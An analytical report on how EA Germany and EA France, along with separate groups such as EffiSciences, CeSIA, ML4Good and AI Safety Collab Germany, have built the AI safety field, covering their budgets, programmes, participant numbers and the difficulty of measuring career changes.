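# EA Germany and EA France in AI safety field-building

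## The two organisations and the ways to build a field

EA Germany and EA France (Altruisme Efficace France) are the national organisations of the effective altruism (EA) movement in their countries. Members of the movement use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and act on what they find by giving money, choosing a career or starting a project. They work on several problems. EA France's one-day summit in Paris in September 2025 included sessions on global health, climate change, animal welfare, nuclear security and the risks of AI.

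AI safety is research, policy and other work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Researchers who test whether a model can deceive its users work in AI safety, as do officials who draft rules for such tests. Field-building uses courses, events, advice and funding to increase the number of people in a field and improve their skills. It supports other people's careers in research and policy but doesn't include doing that work directly.

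EA Germany described one such career in December 2023. Janis Hecker first thought seriously about AI governance (the policy side of AI safety) during the organisation's introductory programme, a fixed-length group course on the ideas of effective altruism. At a weekend retreat in January, Hecker met people already working in the field, and later found more contacts and information about jobs through referrals and the organisation's Slack workspace. Hecker then went to EAGxBerlin and had one-to-one meetings with people from AI governance, climate work and EA movement building. EAGx conferences are regional EA conferences that local teams organise with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the international organisation that funds and supports EA groups.

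EA Germany reported a changed career plan at the end of this route, not a job. Its example of someone moving into paid work is a different person, Fabian Schimpf, who quit a job to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A grant from the Long Term Future Fund paid for the research, and EA Germany acted as the legal employer, which Schimpf thought had saved about a month of sorting out taxes and health insurance. Together, the two cases cover the whole path that field-builders hope for, from first contact through a course and a conference to paid work, but EA Germany did not report that either person had completed all of it.

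### EA Germany

EA Germany is a registered non-profit with more than 100 members and a six-member board. It acts as the umbrella body for the whole German EA community, including non-members. In November 2024 it counted 29 active local groups, each with 5 to 50 active people, for a total of over 300. In the 2022 EA survey, Germany had the third largest national community in the world, with as many respondents as the Netherlands, Switzerland, France and Norway combined.

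EA Germany's paid staff is small and has shrunk. Volunteers ran the organisation until shortly before 2023, when its staff grew to five people, or 4 full-time equivalents (FTE). By November 2024 it had four people and 2.7 FTE. EA Germany gave three reasons: it could not find enough communications talent, money was short, and it saw no high-impact opportunities for its general activities. The last reason is unusual in a post that also asks for donations. It also bears on AI safety, because EA Germany had meant to expand into that field in 2024.

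EA Germany's core spending for 2024 was about €360,000, excluding EAGxBerlin, its service of employing other funders' grantees, and the money it manages for outside projects. CEA, a main funder through its Community Building Grants programme, cut its grant by 40% for 2024. Donors gave €59,000 towards the shortfall and then covered the remaining €37,000. A year later, EA Germany was again waiting for a decision from CEA. A reduced grant for 2025 would have left a gap of up to €74,000, and without a renewal EA Germany lacked the reserves to operate past the end of February.

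The other large grant came from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, through the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden. The money came from the part of Open Philanthropy that works on global health and wellbeing, which is not closely related to AI. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also funds CEA's Community Building Grants, according to *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* (Naomi N, 2026). So the two funders are less independent of each other than their names suggest.

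CEA changed the grants programme in 2026. The funding continues, and EA Germany and EA France are both among that year's eleven grantees. EA Funds, a grant-making arm that CEA absorbed in 2025, is taking over the assessment of grants. CEA has ended the regular check-ins and most of the other help it used to give grantees. Naomi N conceded that grantees would know less about how funders decide, and that groups might find it harder to recruit and keep good staff.

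EA Germany also has a new director, Niels Doehring, a former neuroscientist who organised EAGxBerlin in 2025. Doehring and Milli announced a new emphasis on in-person events in Berlin in *Meet EA Germany's new Director*. EA Germany (2026) planned a retreat of 30 to 40 people for August 2026, about the size of its 2024 retreats. It does not appear to have published a staff count or budget for 2026.

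### EA France

EA France is a non-profit in Paris. Its mission, as stated in makesense's *Altruisme Efficace France*, a profile on a French job site, is to help people and organisations that want to act in the way most beneficial to the world, to make it easier for them to coordinate, and to encourage their involvement, with no mention of AI.

In 2025 EA France had 1.6 full-time paid community builders for the whole country, 1,500 newsletter subscribers, 140 active participants on Slack and a yearly national retreat of more than 60 people. EA Germany's newsletter had over 3,800 subscribers in 2024. EA France does not seem to have published a total budget, but the accounts of the one-day Paris summit give some sense of scale. The summit cost about €40,000, of which tickets covered a tenth, and took roughly 478 paid hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person. A grant from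 CEA's events team paid for a good part of those hours.

The figures for 2026 are again about events. EA France expected around 65 people at its national retreat in October, according to the invitation, *Automnales 2026* (2026). The event page, *EA Summit*, lists the next Paris summit for 5 December 2026. EA France also advertised a one-year role for someone early in their career in *Internship, Community-Building (2026)*. The duties include coaching, career discussions and work on both events.

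Neither team is unusually small by the movement's standards. The 2026 essay *Regional EA groups should incubate more*, by a full-time employee of EA Switzerland, estimates that there are perhaps 40 to 50 FTE of paid EA community builders worldwide, spread over roughly 25 groups, most of which have had 1 to 2 FTE for most of their existence. A group of that size typically runs an introductory course, gives talks at universities, advises people on careers, holds a retreat and regular socials, writes a newsletter, supports volunteers in other cities and raises its own funds. Any work specific to AI safety has to be done alongside these tasks. According to the essay, funders set the priorities ("we do what gets funded"). In summer 2026, Coefficient Giving directly funded some groups' work on careers, on the explicit understanding that the money was not for general community building.

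### Three arrangements

Much of the confusion about what EA organisations do for AI safety comes from running together programmes with different names and different owners.

An EA-branded programme is one that its organisers offer to the public under the effective altruism name, such as EA Germany's introductory programme. AI safety is one of several topics in such a programme, and participants choose whether to pursue it. After EAGxBerlin in 2024, a software developer told EA Germany that they had planned to stay in software but now wanted to try technical AI safety research, which had seemed daunting. The conference had about 500 participants, and a count of the people whom AI safety field-building reached there should include the developer but not every participant.

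An AI-safety-labelled programme is presented under the name of AI safety, whoever runs it. An EA organisation can run such a programme itself. EA Germany planned to do this in 2024, with a course and a German-language website without the EA name. An EA organisation can also host a programme that other people run, as EA Germany does for the training programme ML4Good Germany through fiscal sponsorship. In this arrangement, a registered organisation receives and manages money for a project that has no legal body of its own. This kind of hosting is mostly administration. It may make a course possible, but the host does not teach the course and should not get the same credit for its graduates as for graduates of its own courses.

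A standalone AI safety group, such as the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris, has its own name and leadership and works only on AI safety, whatever its members' ties to effective altruism. Those ties can remain close. When CeSIA looked for a head of policy analysis in 2026, the vacancy appeared on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*. Some groups, such as EffiSciences, a French non-profit that began in January 2022, fit the definition only in part. EffiSciences has its own name and leadership, but *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit*, by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, described it as also working on biological risks and climate change.

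Projects can also move from one arrangement to another. Pivotal Research, which now runs a research fellowship in London, started as the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, with EA Switzerland as its host and fiscal sponsor. EA Switzerland has since sorted its projects into those meant to leave and those meant to stay, according to *Regional EA groups should incubate more*. Projects meant to leave get their own names, budget lines and introductions to funders, while those meant to stay run under the organisation's name and grant. The essay's test of independence is whether a project would carry on if the parent organisation stopped tomorrow. Having a separate legal entity is not enough if the parent still does the payroll and fundraising.

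### How to measure the work

Field-builders tend to picture their work as a funnel and can count the people at each stage. Many people hear of a subject, some apply for a course, fewer finish it, and a handful change careers.

Application and completion numbers are the easiest to collect because organisers already have them. About 50 people applied to the summer 2024 round of EA Germany's career planning programme, and 23 completed it successfully. These numbers show whether there is demand and whether a course holds people's attention, but not whether anyone's work changed.

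Satisfaction scores are easy to collect with one more form, but people can enjoy an event without changing jobs afterwards. Participants in the Paris summit gave it an average of 6.1 out of 7, though only 73 of the 217 filled in the form, and people who enjoyed the day were probably more willing to do so. In the same report, EA France noted "no obvious short-term effects" such as fellowships, and called the results on its core metrics slightly disappointing. It suspected that the main benefit was to the standing of effective altruism in France, which it had no good way to track.

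Career changes are closer to the purpose of field-building. CEA (2026) says it mainly wants growth in the later stages of its own funnel because numbers there reflect realised impact, while numbers from earlier stages reflect only potential impact. But "career change" can mean anything from a revised plan, like Hecker's, to a resignation, like Schimpf's, and a plan is much easier to report. For AI safety, the total also needs to be split by cause, since an EA organisation counts a move into animal welfare as an equal success.

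These later results are hard to collect partly because they take a long time to appear. In *Running a professional engine on hobbyist fuel*, a community organiser recalls a woman who came quietly to a talk on AI governance and two years later had narrowed her career to three paths she had not known existed. Grants for this kind of work usually run for a year, so the report to the funder is due before such results are known. Somebody also has to keep asking participants what they went on to do. In 2024, EA Germany sent 320 people individual suggestions of jobs and fellowships, but too few replied for it to judge whether the suggestions had helped.

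Even a complete record of participants' careers would not show the programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. If *N* people finish a course, a share *p* of them go on to work in AI safety, and a share *q* would have done so anyway, the effect is *N* × (*p* − *q*) people. Suppose 20 people finish, 5 of them find such work, and 4 of those 5 would have found it anyway. The course then added one person to the field, and perhaps got the other four there somewhat sooner.

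Organisers can observe *p* if they wait long enough. Nobody observes *q*, but there is reason to think it is often high, because applicants are already interested. EA Netherlands (2026) found that many participants in its earlier cohorts had spent more than 50 hours on EA material before signing up, and thought these people were more likely to have joined the community eventually anyway. The best estimate of *q* would come from comparing participants with similar people who did not get a place, ideally with places assigned at random. With twenty-odd graduates a round, the comparison would be very noisy, and even more so if EA Germany is right that most of its impact will come from a few individuals, because one person could then determine whether a cohort appears worth the money. Neither EA Germany nor EA France appears to have published such a comparison.

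Tegeler (2025) wrote in *EA Germany's Strategy for 2025* that the organisation was unsure how reliable its metrics were and how well they predicted outcomes. It planned to give more weight to career changes, donation pledges and how people's involvement developed over time, while still tracking completion and satisfaction. It also planned to admit participants more selectively, partly so that more of them would finish. Stricter selection is sensible if staff time is scarce, but it makes the figures harder to interpret. It brings in people who are more likely to complete a course and change career, but also more likely to have changed career without it. Both *p* and *q* therefore rise, and the completion rate can improve while the counterfactual effect stays the same.

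It is easier to find out whether a service adds anything than whether a course does. EA Germany acts as legal employer for grantees, and it planned to assess what this adds by listing the alternatives open to them. Tegeler admitted that, after hiring 12 grantees in a year, it had not yet done so in detail.

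## What EA Germany and EA France have run, and with what results

### EA Germany's plan for 2024

In December 2023, EA Germany announced that it would expand into AI safety field-building. Many people in the German community already worked in AI safety or were doing related PhDs, but EA Germany thought that others in the country who might join them had too little guidance.

A reader asked EA Germany why it wanted to steer people towards global catastrophic risks, the category in which it placed AI, rather than other causes. EA Germany answered that if AI powerful enough to transform society arrives within years, the field needs experienced people very soon, and staff time is best spent finding professionals who could switch now. If such AI takes longer, it said, helping students think about which problems to work on matters more. EA Germany thought both scenarios credible enough to put resources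 into each. Its existing programmes mostly served people already drawn to effective altruism, so the new projects focused more on professionals.

For the first of the four, staff would look in German universities and companies for information security experts, machine learning PhD students and senior employees whom AI safety organisations could hire directly. Experts from the community would then give presentations to them, with training from EA Germany.

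The second was a German-language website and newsletter with translated material, such as the AI safety guide by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. EA Germany would consider the site a success if it led at least five promising people to productive one-to-one meetings and introductions to opportunities.

The third was a course, AI Safety Fundamentals, which volunteers would lead in local groups near important universities. EA Germany wanted at least 15 people to complete it, participants to give it an average likelihood-to-recommend score above 8, and its costs to be no higher than those of the introductory programme.

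The last project was a series of events and retreats on catastrophic risks, meant partly to replace the AI Safety Europe Retreat, which had gone well but was no longer held. The test was to hold one event with funding from EA-aligned donors and at least 20 participants from the target group. EA Germany also planned a four-to-six-week policy course covering more than AI.

None of the four AI safety projects was meant to rely on the EA name. EA Germany regarded AI safety as distinct from effective altruism and wanted to talk to people about the field rather than EA frameworks. It was unsure how association with the EA brand would affect such work, and how much difference individual recruits make when they join AI safety organisations.

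The targets were modest. The course aimed for 15 completions, while 22 people finished EA Germany's introductory programme in summer 2024. The course's three criteria covered whether people finished it, whether they liked it and how much it cost, but not whether anyone found work in AI safety.

### Why none of it started

Eleven months later, EA Germany reported that "we did not find a good fit" for the planned interventions and that it had not started any specific project on catastrophic risks. It offered to share the information and assessments it had collected with anyone who wanted to take on a project. Its report did not include them, so the poor fit could mean too little demand, too few facilitators, other groups already doing the work, or a team with the wrong skills.

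EA Germany described staffing problems in the same report. Its communications manager was on sick leave for the whole year, and one of its two directors cut their hours significantly in August. EA Germany gave this as a reason why its 2024 trials in general had gone less well than they could have. It did not link the shortage to the AI safety projects specifically, but the shortage probably hurt them too, since a website, a newsletter and an outreach campaign are largely communications work. EA Germany did cite a lack of capacity as the reason it never started two other programmes, the policy course and a project to find promising local opportunities by consulting experts.

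The trials EA Germany did run that year were all general. It held two online meetups with 22 and 19 participants, sent people job recommendations, tried free Google advertising and recruited volunteers. It also approached the media, which led to two podcast appearances and a guest article. It concluded that it had spread its time over too many projects.

EA Germany usually runs a new programme once, assesses it, and then stops, changes or continues it. The AI safety projects never had a first run, so their failure to start is weak evidence about demand and no evidence about whether German professionals would respond better to an AI safety course without the EA name.

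### The strategy for 2025

EA Germany (2025) left the AI safety projects out of its next strategy and chose a new audience, the scholarship holders of the *Begabtenförderwerke*, the German organisations that support gifted students. Applications to its programmes had fallen over the previous year, and it had data from other people's programmes in Germany suggesting that people with certain achievements were several times more likely to change their career plans. It planned a weekend seminar where speakers would present the most important causes and encourage participants to act on them, especially in their careers. Individuals had already organised similar seminars within the largest of these organisations. EA Germany admitted that if the project failed, it would have no impressive results to show at the end of the year.

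This was nearly the reverse of the 2024 plan. An information security expert could start at an AI safety organisation within months, while a gifted undergraduate may need years and may well choose another cause. By EA Germany's own reasoning, the seminar makes most sense if transformative AI is still a long way off. The group's strategy does not discuss when transformative AI might arrive.

EA Germany's other large change was to hand some of its work to CEA. CEA would run the introductory programme, while EA Germany promoted it and helped form in-person groups. CEA would also take over the regular calls and retreats for local organisers. The last retreat had drawn 16 participants, down from 20 to 30 in the past. EA Germany planned to focus on fewer, more committed people and follow up with them more often. This might help people who want to work on AI safety, but no more than it would help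 people interested in farm animals.

EA Germany does not appear to have published a 2025 annual report, a 2026 strategy, or any results from the seminar. It also does not seem to have announced an AI safety course or coaching scheme of its own since dropping the 2024 plan. When Doehring and Milli invited people to hear the new director's priorities, they mentioned only the in-person events in Berlin, though a short notice for an evening talk would not usually set out a full programme.

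### Career planning, calls and job recommendations

EA Germany has no AI safety programme of its own, but its general services, especially those for careers, have reached people who might enter the field.

The career planning programme gives participants a structure for working through their plans and a group of peers to comment on them. EA Germany first ran a bare version in 2023 to test the idea. In the second cohort, in summer 2024, 23 people completed the programme. Teachers then helped improve the curriculum, but many participants in the third cohort dropped out early or never attended.

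EA Germany then gave the programme "one last chance". A course design expert helped rework it around practical exercises, and the new version ran online for six weeks, from 25 August to 3 October 2025, with weekly calls in German or English. EA Germany planned to accept people from anywhere in the European time zones. It had asked CEA to run the programme jointly, but CEA lacked the capacity. EA Germany does not seem to have published how many people finished the redesigned course, or whether it continued the programme afterwards.

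The advertisement for that run listed AI safety as one of four example fields, alongside global health, animal welfare and pandemic prevention. The individual outcomes that EA Germany has publicised are outside AI safety. One participant, Henning Peters, entered a charity incubation programme that he had not heard of before the course and cofounded an organisation there. Another, Paul Wochner, decided to stay in consulting and donate to animal welfare. Some of the other graduates may have gone into AI safety, but EA Germany has given no breakdown by cause.

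The career calls have the same gap. For two years EA Germany offered a 30-minute call to anyone who filled in a very short form, and in 2024 it received 99 applications and held 77 calls. It found that it could do little for people who had taken no step such as donating or volunteering, had not begun to plan a career and had no clear question. It now emails these applicants individual suggestions instead of offering them a call. This is a sensible use of a small team's time, and it probably favours people already heading for a particular field. Because of this change, a fall in calls after 2024 would not necessarily be a bad sign.

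The job recommendations came closest to placing people in work. EA Germany's staff planned to meet weekly to match people they knew with open positions, and aimed for at least 15 promising candidates to apply within three months. Between January and November 2024 they contacted 320 people about more than 100 openings, mostly jobs and some fellowships. Too few people replied to show whether 15 of them had applied. In 2025 EA Germany began automatically asking every recipient whether they had applied, and planned to decide in July whether to continue. It has apparently not reported the decision.

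### EAGxBerlin

EAGxBerlin reaches far more people than any of these services. About 500 people attended in 2024, and more than 500 had registered for the October 2025 conference before applications closed. The EAGxBerlin team expected more than 600 at the conference of 13 to 15 November 2026, but attendance figures and results for it do not seem to be out yet.

It is harder to establish how much of the programme deals with AI. In 2024 the EAGxBerlin organisers listed seven areas for sessions: biosecurity, global health and development, climate change, AI safety, animal welfare, policy change and effective giving. They also put on a musical about an AI that gains consciousness. For 2025 and 2026 they advertised sessions on global challenges in general and named no causes on the event pages, so the AI share of those two programmes is unknown. That share would be an imperfect guide anyway,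 because a schedule of talks does not include conversations between attendees. The software developer who turned to technical AI safety research after the 2024 conference had also sought advice there from people in the field.

The audience has shifted somewhat towards the people EA Germany had hoped to reach with its AI safety outreach. In 2025 the organisers listed students first among those who would benefit. In 2026 they listed mid- and late-career professionals first, and narrowed the student group to final-year students and recent graduates.

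The conference is expensive to run. The EAGxBerlin organisers put the cost of EAGx events at €500 to €1,000 per person and suggested a donation of about €120. For 500 people, that is €250,000 to €500,000, about as much as EA Germany's core spending in 2024. The cost is reasonable if the conference leads a few attendees to take up important work they would not otherwise have done. The organisers have published little evidence of this beyond individual testimonies.

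Carolin Basilowski led the EAGxBerlin team in 2023 and then became an operations associate at Training for Good. Basilowski told EA Germany that they would have applied for the job anyway but doubted that they would have got it without the conference on their record. This is one of the better testimonies because, unlike most praise for such events, it includes an explicit judgement about what would have happened otherwise. However, it concerns a career in operations, and Basilowski did not connect it with AI safety.

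### Work for other people's projects

EA Germany's most direct contribution to AI safety has been its employer-of-record service, under which it becomes the legal employer of people who have won grants from international funders. It keeps 6% of each grant for its operating costs. In 2024 it employed 12 grantees this way, including Max Räuker, who worked on a field-building project in AI governance.

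Fabian Schimpf, the alignment researcher for whom EA Germany also acted as employer, had avoided independent research because the administrative effort was unknown. Knowing that somebody else would handle it "massively lowered the perceived barrier" to applying for a grant, and Schimpf was unsure about taking that route without the service. This is some evidence that the service can change what people do, but it is only one account, which EA Germany selected for a post that asked for donations. The effect is plausible, and it would matter most for people who have research ideas but no institution to support them, and much less for anyone who could easily find another employer of record.

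Its other administrative service is fiscal sponsorship, which nine local groups and projects used in 2024, including EA Ulm, EA Freiburg and ML4Good Germany. For ML4Good, EA Germany received €37,098 from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and €53,000 in 2024. If it kept the same 6% of these grants, about €5,400 of the €90,098 total went towards its own costs.

ML4Good is therefore the clearest case of AI safety money passing through EA Germany, which started no AI safety projects of its own that year. EA Germany already had the bank account, bookkeeping and some legal knowledge that a host needs, whereas its own course would have needed a curriculum, facilitators and someone to recruit participants. An organiser from EA Ulm said that having a host also lets groups spend their time on events instead of maintaining bank accounts or routing grants through private ones.

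### EA France's Paris summit

EA France's best-documented activity is the summit in Paris on 13 September 2025. EA France designed it as an introduction to effective altruism, entirely in French, and put less emphasis on networking than EAGx organisers do. It checked in 217 participants, including more than 25 volunteers, and its staff had never met half of the participants. Only 3.9% described themselves as students, while 48% of those who gave a single occupation were employed. This is an unusual crowd for an EA event, and perhaps a useful one for AI safety, because many attendees already had a profession.

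According to the feedback forms, the best-attended sessions were the opening talk on what effective altruism is and the panel on AI safety. Most sessions drew 40 to 80 people, but nobody counted attendance at the door, and the ranking is based on the same 73 responses as the satisfaction score of 6.1 out of 7. EA France recorded half the sessions, and many participants realised they could skip a talk and watch it later. The forms suggest that people who came for a broader introduction were interested in AI safety, but they cannot show how many followed it up.

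Few people seem to have followed up on anything in the short term. EA France compared activity around the summit with its usual levels:

| Measure | Change around the summit |
|---|---|
| Website traffic | Strong rise, but temporary |
| Newsletter subscriptions | A handful more than usual |
| Requests for one-to-one calls | A few more than usual |
| Fellowship applications | A few more than usual |
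| Attendance at Paris socials | Small rise |
| Applications for the national retreat | Slight fall |

EA France suspected the retreat lost applicants because it took place only six weeks later. It also passed 18 people on to High Impact Professionals, which keeps a directory of people looking for such work. None of these figures is reported separately for AI safety.

Ticket sales of €3,978 reduced the cost of the summit from about €40,000 to €36,000, or €166 for each of the 217 participants. Excluding the volunteers, who were there to work, the cost per participant is closer to €190. Both figures leave out part of the staff time. CEA's grant included €8,410 for paid hours, and EA France covered the rest of the roughly 478 hours in its annual expenses. Volunteers gave more than 100 hours during the event and dozens before it. The summit was still much cheaper per person than an EAGx conference,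 as expected for a one-day event with fewer meetings to arrange. Its cost per person who moved into AI safety is unknown because EA France did not report any such moves.

### EA France's coaching, fellowships and Job Engagé

EA France also offers one-to-one calls and fellowships, and its 2026 internship included coaching and career discussions. It is unclear how much of this concerns AI safety. The summit report gives only the small changes in demand for calls and fellowships, not what participants discuss or study, how many finish, or what they do afterwards. A fellowship in an EA group can be a short reading course on the movement's ideas, so these fellowships may not be paid research posts in AI safety.

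It is even less clear whether Job Engagé, EA France's career platform, has launched or covers AI safety jobs, so it can't be counted as a working route into the field. It is also unclear whether EA France has offered AI safety coaching or run its own cohort, and what results it had in 2025 and 2026 beyond the summit. For now, the Paris panel is the only EA France activity specifically on AI safety with any measure of interest, and that measure comes from a third of the people who attended that day.

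## What separate AI safety groups have done in the two countries

### From EffiSciences to CeSIA

EffiSciences, a group separate from EA France, had been teaching AI safety to French students for about three years when EA France held its Paris panel in 2025. An early Open Philanthropy grant of $9,600, which described EffiSciences as a university student group, paid for programmes encouraging students to research existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). By mid-2023, EffiSciences had four employees and about 20 volunteers.

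In spring 2024 EffiSciences set up CeSIA, which at first had no legal entity of its own and received donations through EffiSciences. CeSIA's appeal on Manifund, a website where projects raise money publicly, set out a budget of $338,000 for its first 12 months, close to EA Germany's core spending that year. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, asked on the site why such a small organisation wanted to do advocacy, research and field-building at once. Florent Berthet of CeSIA replied that CeSIA wanted to find out which activities worked and could drop the others.

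Berthet is also the clearest link to EA France, having co-founded and run it before directing EffiSciences and then becoming CeSIA's head of operations. Neither EffiSciences nor CeSIA names EA France as a host, funder or partner when describing itself, so despite the shared founder there is no clear basis for crediting EA France with their results. Some of their money did come from funders close to effective altruism. EffiSciences listed Open Philanthropy among its recent funders, and CeSIA listed Effektiv Spenden and Longview Philanthropy. CeSIA also listed the European Commission's Erasmus+ programme, which paid for some of the training camps.

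EffiSciences tried several ways of teaching AI safety in its first year or so, and Dana and colleagues published the results, including the poor ones:

| Format | Students | Result by mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ML4Good, two ten-day camps | 36 | 16 highly involved |
| Turing Seminar, three university courses | 40 | 5 seeking further training, 2 due to teach it |
| One-day version of the seminar, held three times | 45 | None reported |
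| Two educational hackathons | 150 | 3 highly involved |
| Introductory talks | 250 | About 10 still in contact |
| Four self-study groups | 20 | Groups soon stopped meeting |

The hackathons cost about €12,000, or €4,000 for each person who became highly involved. The camps cost about €900 per participant, and roughly half as much as the hackathons for each person who became highly involved. This comparison somewhat overstates the camps' advantage, because a student willing to give up ten days is already keener than one who comes to a hackathon. Some students also took part in more than one format, and most members of the self-study groups had already been to a camp. These groups had no set curriculum and little mentoring, and several met only online. A weekly in-person gathering at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris did better, growing from a couple of people to about 15.

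### How an ML4Good camp works

ML4Good began as an EffiSciences project and now has its own organisation. Its director, Nia Gardner, and two other people organised a German camp with help from EffiSciences. Carolina Oliveira, then the only other full-time employee, explained the selection process in an interview with Gaspar. Each camp recruits from one region of the world and gets 130 to 150 written applications. Staff read them all and invite about 40 people to a 15-minute interview, a step they added because language models had made written applications harder to judge. The interviewers ask three or four questions, mainly about motivation and plans, and choose about 20 people.

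Participants agree to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation and to fill in surveys afterwards. They live together for eight days with at least one teacher and usually two to four assistants. Teaching, meals and accommodation are free.

The first camps lasted ten days and started with about seven hours of technical work a day. Participants began with PyTorch, a software library for machine learning, then built a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. They also learned the basics of reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, and of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In the evenings they heard talks and summaries of AI safety research. Towards the end they spent more time on reading and small projects.

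Participants now choose between a technical track and one on governance and strategy. Oliveira estimated that about 40% of the governance curriculum came from the technical one. Participants get little organised follow-up after a camp beyond surveys, updates and occasional meetups.

The camp lasted ten days, which is too short to train a researcher. Dana and colleagues made it shorter than MLAB, the more expensive bootcamp that inspired it, because they thought most of the value came from getting people started by showing them they could do meaningful work within two years.

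### What the first two French camps achieved

Dana and colleagues counted 16 of 36 people as highly involved. That is a large share, but their definition was broad and included people who were studying the subject, writing blog posts or helping to teach courses, as well as those with internships or policy work.

They also made a stricter estimate, of how much full-time work people would do in the coming months because of the camps. They put this at 7.4 counterfactual FTE, or a little under half a full-time worker for each highly involved person. The cost per FTE is then:

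36 × €900 / 7.4 = €32,400 / 7.4 ≈ €4,400

The 7.4 figure covers only "the coming months" and includes time spent studying, so €4,400 is not the cost of a new career in AI safety. The figure also rests on the organisers' own judgement of what their students would otherwise have done, with no comparison group.

The €900 is also uncertain, because Dana and colleagues did not list what it included, and it may leave out some or all of the staff's time. Oliveira later gave an average budget of about €30,000 per camp, with staff as the largest cost. For 20 participants that is €1,500 each, which would raise the cost per FTE to about €7,300. The camp that EA Germany hosted in 2024 cost even more, with a €53,000 grant for a single ten-day camp, according to Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp 2024* (2024). If the two French camps had cost that much each, the cost per FTE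 would be about €14,300. Even this might be good value, but the estimates vary so much that the €4,400 figure is unreliable.

The early results are also hard to apply to today's camps. For the autumn 2026 camps, ML4Good (2026) asked for people who had already taken a first step into AI safety, such as finishing a course or reading widely. As with EA Germany's stricter admissions, this requirement makes a high success rate harder to interpret.

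ML4Good could compare its participants with the 20 or so interviewees it turns down each round, although the participants were presumably stronger candidates to begin with. It does not appear to have published such a comparison.

### University courses and recent results in France

EffiSciences also put AI safety into French university degrees, which no EA organisation in either country seems to have done. Its Turing Seminar had ten two-hour sessions on topics including the current abilities of AI systems, the threats they might pose, and interpretability methods. It ran as an accredited course at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, including in Paris-Saclay's MVA master's programme, which trains many of France's leading AI researchers.

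Dana and colleagues said that the course "hasn't been a very efficient way of engaging people", partly because top students wanted internships in France and could find none in AI safety. They kept it because it gave them credibility with universities. The shortage of places also affected their other programmes, and EffiSciences said it could cause the whole effort to fail. EffiSciences planned to offer internships itself and had one research intern by mid-2023.

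CeSIA took over the courses and turned the material into a textbook, the AI Safety Atlas. By late 2024 CeSIA had eight employees and had shifted much of its effort to policy and public outreach. It advised or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers, and one of the resulting videos got more than three million views in a month.

CeSIA's newest results are mostly policy work. In its *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, a newsletter on a poll it commissioned, 42% of respondents wanted to slow AI development sharply or pause it for a time. Its *Attachez vos ceintures* reports an open letter of 9 July 2026 that CeSIA signed with six other European organisations and several prominent researchers, urging the European Commission to enforce the EU's AI Act. This work may matter more than any course, but it is little evidence of how many people CeSIA has brought into the field.

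The recent figures on training are large and loosely defined. On a page about the textbook's use, CeSIA reports more than 550 students a year in AI safety training programmes, about 250 of them at ML4Good camps. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who directs CeSIA and designed the ML4Good curriculum, reports in *CV Segerie 2026* that 98% of participants would recommend the camps and that "hundreds of professionals have transitioned to AI safety careers" through CeSIA and ML4Good (Ségerie, 2026).

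The CV also says that others have repeated the camp more than 20 times. At 20 people a camp, 20 camps would make 400 participants, so "hundreds" of transitions would require a very high rate of career change, many more camps, or a generous definition of a transition. ML4Good lists employers that have hired its alumni, including the UK AI Safety Institute and the European Commission. Field-builders hope for careers like these, but ML4Good doesn't say how many people went to each employer, so the list can't be used to calculate a success rate.

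ML4Good has grown. It received a grant of £114,504 in January 2025 (Open Philanthropy, *ML4Good*, 2025). For spring 2026, it advertised six camps in Europe, Canada and South Africa. It advertised four more for that autumn, three of them in France.

### AI Safety Collab Germany

In Germany, the closest thing to the course that EA Germany planned was AI Safety Collab Germany. Volunteers or other moderators led weekly discussion groups, mostly online, and participants read for two to three hours before each session. They could choose between alignment and governance. The organisers collected the following figures for the first two cohorts:

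| Measure | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 118 | 83 |
| Attended at least one session | 63 | 60 |
| Completed the course | 30 | 38 |
| Projects submitted | Fewer than 5 | 2 |
| Survey responses | About 18 | About 8 |
| Likelihood to recommend, out of 10 | About 7.8 | About 7 |
| Would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety | About 50% | About 25% |
| Interested in an AI safety career | About 25% | About 25% |

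Completion rose from just under half of active participants to nearly two thirds. The career figures are much weaker than they look because they rest on so few people. A quarter of 18 responses is four or five people, and a quarter of 8 is two, so only six or seven of the 123 active participants across both cohorts said they had such plans. Others may have had plans but not answered the survey, though those who answered were probably keener. "Plans" also included internships and theses, and nobody seems to have published what these people did next.

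The share of people who would not otherwise have engaged fell from 50% to 25%, but this comparison has the same problem, since it is between about nine people and two. AIS Collab Germany called its results indicative and recommended a follow-up survey after three months.

EA Germany had wanted its own course to have at least 15 completions and an average recommendation score above 8. Both cohorts of AI Safety Collab Germany easily met the completion target, but neither met the score target. A German AI safety course could therefore fill its places without EA Germany. AI Safety Collab Germany reported 9 to 10 hours of organisational work per successful participant, which it considered similar to other introductory programmes. Its first cohort started around the time EA Germany announced its plan. An existing course would have been a good reason not to start another, but EA Germany did not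 give this as its reason.

The course's report gives a contact address but no organisers' names, so it is harder to say who ran it. Evander Hammer, another organiser of the German ML4Good camp, later mentioned working on AI Safety Collab. There is no sign that EA Germany ran the course. The report recommends more outreach to "non-EA networks", so many participants probably still came through EA contacts.

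The programme expanded abroad in 2025, when it received 372 applications, accepted 312 people and assigned 236 to groups. London had the most participants, with 32, followed by Paris with 15 and Berlin with 12. The report gives no completion figures for this round. It counts all 236 people assigned to groups as "active", whereas the earlier figure of 60 counted only people who attended at least one session, so the two are not directly comparable. The 2025 figures are still strong evidence of demand, especially as the organisers did little advertising, but the course was international and German residents may have made up only a small part of it.

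### Safe AI Germany

Germany had local AI safety groups in cities such as Aachen, Saarbrücken and Berlin, but no national one until Jessica Pu Wang started Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) in January 2026. Wang, a mathematician, had previously helped with ML4Good and AI Safety Collab, according to *Jessica Pu Wang*, a profile by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that gave Wang a fellowship for SAIGE.

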